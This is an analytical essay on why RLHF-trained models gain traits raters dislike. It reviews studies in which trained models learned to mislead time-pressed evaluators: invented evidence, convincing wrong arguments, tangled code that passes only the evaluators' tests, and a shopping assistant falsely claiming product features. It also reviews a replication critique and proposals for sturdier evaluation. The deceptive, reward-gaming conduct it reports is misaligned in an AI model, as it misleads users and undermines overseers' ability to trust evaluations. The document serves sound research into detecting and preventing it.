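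That test requires more than counting the word. Wu and colleagues propose recording two rates, the share of responses that contain an expression and the share in which people judge it unnecessary. Both are useful because most uses of "frog" in OpenAI's search turned out to be legitimate.

OpenAI could investigate the source of the creature metaphors using the outputs it has already compared. For each metaphor, it would write a plain version and an equally playful version without a creature, then score all three with the Nerdy signal. People from the pool behind the signal would choose between the versions with the Nerdy prompt in view. Comparing their choices with the scores, on outputs from the starting policy and from late in training, would distinguish between rater preference, reward model misgeneralization and policy exploitation. For example, if people liked the two playful versions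 equally but the signal scored the one with the creature higher even on the starting policy's outputs, the signal had misgeneralized.

OpenAI has people who could do this work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, summarizing reporting by 404 Media in September 2026, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies, including for sycophancy. It also reports that some were fired for letting AI do the rating, and that one contractor, who had worked for several companies, sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. If a fifth of the votes were random, a 62% preference would appear as about 60%. Votes written by a chatbot would do more damage, because they could add a model's own bias toward goblins to the data meant to check for it.

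## Raters who approve wrong answers

A contractor who votes at random adds noise, which averages out over enough votes. Raters who try hard and still approve wrong answers do more damage, because they make the same kinds of mistakes. New raters working under the same conditions will repeat those mistakes, so fresh human judgments can miss the problem. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where Wen and colleagues measured both which answers people approved and which were correct.

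### Correctness, hurried approval and the training score

Of the three rewards described earlier, correctness is the hardest to establish, because it often takes several experts with no time limit. Approval usually comes from one person in a hurry, who takes shortcuts and overlooks subtle errors. Misgeneralization and exploitation, as defined so far, are gaps between the training score, or proxy, and people's approval, so neither covers a gap between approval and correctness.

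The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people had determined the correct answer with no time limit. In the programming task, a model wrote a solution to an algorithmic problem, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

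Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models against three proxies:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers with arguments.
- A general reward model, also for reading, learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

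The evaluators were competent and had reason to be accurate. For the reading task, the team hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. It kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial and paid them twice as much for a correct verdict. They had three minutes per question, although the passage would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which model had produced an output.

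| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it compares the models on the same questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance.

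The first two rows also show which outputs received the extra approval. Approving a wrong output raises the approval and error rates equally, while approving a correct one raises approval and lowers error. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so if correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In reading with the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points as a share of all answers, and approved correct ones fell by 4.8.

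In a control experiment, the team trained models on correctness itself. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reading model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to argue for it, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Evaluators' votes could therefore have favoured a worse model over a better one.

### What the trained models' answers were like

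After training, the models were wrong about as often as before, but their wrong answers looked more convincing. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the model argued consistently and quoted plausible passages or statistics, and its errors were subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

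The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading it. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the starting policy's wrong programs usually failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program convinced its evaluator despite passing 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the starting policy's program passed 58.3% and failed to convince its evaluator.

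Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting policy's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

### A failed replication

The experiment is less typical of RLHF than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading task with the general reward model in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy score rises and correctness doesn't, and found that the training setup caused it. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and the reward model received none of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

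The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not reward it for being correct. In the rerun, the trained models stuck to one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, which required a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but removed the story, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy score rose, so the original result also depended on the older model or its prompts.

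In a reply printed in the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team says it designed the setup to model flawed supervision. The team argues that people with little time can't check long articles either, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. This is a fair reason to study such a setup, but the original paper called its pipeline standard and did not mention that the reward model was not given the passage.

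The replication covers one of the three settings and does not repeat the human study. The code for the programming setting cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming result. The replication weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The human verdicts still show how raters vote when a model becomes more convincing without becoming more correct, whatever the cause.

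### Which source applies

In programming, the votes suggest that the two-test proxy faithfully reflected rater preference. The proxy's correlation with the evaluators' votes was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Real correctness had a lower correlation with their votes, at 0.49.

The reading task is harder to classify. The reward models could not penalize an answer for contradicting the passage, because the passage was not in their input. The evaluators, who had the passage, withheld approval from more than half of the starting policy's wrong answers. So the reward models probably overrated plausible wrong answers even on ordinary outputs, which is misgeneralization. The people who provided the data for the task-specific reward model had no time limit, but they hadn't seen the whole story either. Measuring the error would require comparing that reward model's predicted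 approval with the evaluators' actual approval for each output, and Wen and colleagues didn't report this comparison.

Calling the programming result a rater preference is still awkward, because the evaluators wanted correct programs and would have rejected the incorrect ones if they had seen the failed tests. One solution is to define rater preference as what raters would choose with enough time and information. The other is to define it by the votes they cast and count their mistakes as a fourth source of the trait.

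The three schemes can give different diagnoses, as an invented example shows. It uses the same weak pressure as before (β = 1) and a trait that appears in 20% of responses, such as a polished argument for a wrong answer. Raters with plenty of time would score responses with the trait 0.5 below other responses, hurried raters score them 0.3 above, and the reward model scores them 0.5 above. By the earlier formula, the trait grows by 8 percentage points. The three schemes divide that growth as follows.

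| Scheme | Rater preference | Raters' mistakes | Reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as cast | +4.8 | not counted | +3.2 |
| Considered judgment | −8.0 | not counted | +16.0 |
| Fourth source | −8.0 | +12.8 | +3.2 |

If a developer measures preference by the votes as cast, most of the growth looks like something people want, and the developer might leave it alone. Measured against considered judgment instead, all of it looks like the reward model's fault. The developer might then collect more votes from the same hurried raters and refit the reward model, which could remove at most the 3.2 points that separate the reward model from those raters. The largest cause is the conditions under which people judged, and only the fourth source identifies it.

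This scheme is therefore better wherever someone can check the answer. It adds the term β × Cov(t, h − c) to the formula, where h is the utility implied by hurried votes and c is the utility under considered judgment. Measuring this term requires both hurried and considered human verdicts on the same outputs. It is easy to decide what counts as a considered verdict for a program with 34 tests, but much harder for a matter of taste. Some users may still like flattery however long they think about it. For such traits, it is safer to report the votes as cast and state how people cast them.

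### Votes that depend on the rater's condition

Strain, as well as time, may affect how raters vote. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest in their proposal *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (July 2026, revised in September) that raters who work under pressure or read distressing material for long periods may come to favour different responses. They guess that these raters favour replies that validate feelings at once and put off giving advice.

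Strain on raters could matter even if it changes few votes. If a fifth of the votes come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating reply, an even split becomes 53% in favor of validating replies. The resulting score difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of such replies by about 20 at β = 25. Collecting more votes doesn't remove the shift if the strain is a regular part of the work.

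Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also shift their judgments together, which makes the bias harder to measure. In the proposal's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give only as much precision as 48 independent raters.

The idea would gain support if a rater's choices drifted during a session, and drifted further as distressing prompts made up more of their recent work. It would also gain support if the changes were largest on sensitive topics, and if raters shifted at the same time after events such as a change in company policy. It would lose support if choices stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and instructions.

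Most preference datasets lack the information needed to settle the matter. Besides the rater identities and exposure histories mentioned earlier, they omit breaks, workload, psychological support and the other jobs a rater had been doing, such as labelling violent content for a safety filter. Timestamps are more common and would at least allow an estimate of session length.

The proposal is a framework and contains no data. Its numbers are illustrative, and the evidence of strain it cites comes mostly from content moderation, not preference ranking. Its planned pilot would measure validating language in three versions of Tülu 3. That can test the measuring tools but can't show whether the language came from raters. GPT-4o, not people, judged the newly generated comparisons used to train the second version.

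The idea still affects how to interpret the fresh-judgment test. If rested raters reject a trait that strained raters favoured, the reward model will seem to have misgeneralized, even though it learned its data accurately. If the fresh raters are as strained as the first group, the test will not detect a problem.

### Making the test harder to fool

Questions with known answers are the most direct safeguard, but developers have to use them on the trained policy's outputs as well as the starting policy's. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct both before and after training, and raters always approve 80% of the correct ones. If approval of wrong programs rises from 30% to 48%, about as it did in the experiment, overall approval rises from 50% to 61%. A developer who had measured the raters' mistakes only before training would calculate that 62% of the programs were now correct. Checking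 raters' judgments of about 110 wrong outputs from each policy would usually be enough to detect the rise in approval of wrong programs.

Raters also need more time, at least for a sample of answers. They used all three minutes in the reading task and averaged more than nine of the ten available in programming. Any difference between their timed and untimed verdicts gives an estimate of their mistakes. Experts may help as well, though Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability. Tools can replace some expertise. Some earlier studies of the reading task gave judges a program that checked whether a quotation appeared in the story, which would expose invented quotations but not selective ones.

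Raters' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. After the reading model was trained with RLHF, evaluators marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. An automatic detector based on a model's internal activity did no better than guessing on the RLHF-trained programming model, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

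Advice has no answer key, but raters can judge it once they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A large language model played the customer, decided whether to buy a product on the assistant's advice, and then chose the better of two conversations. A purchase that lacked a required feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on its price. When the customer judged right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction, but the average score fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. When the customer saw whether the product met the requirement before judging, both satisfaction and the average score rose.

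The same simulated customer gave both kinds of verdict, so the difference between them came from the missing information and not from taste. In a study Liang and colleagues also ran with human participants, people made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used the assistant trained on delayed verdicts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but empty rhetoric and unverified claims became more common in the paper's shopping tests.

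A second look has its own bias, because people who know that a choice turned out badly may blame advice that was reasonable at the time. Raters should therefore see what the adviser knew as well as the result. In a version of Wen and colleagues' programming task with a second look, each evaluator would choose between the two models' programs after ten minutes, see all the test results, and then choose again. The first choices would show which program hurried raters prefer, and the change between rounds would show how much of that preference depended on errors they had missed.
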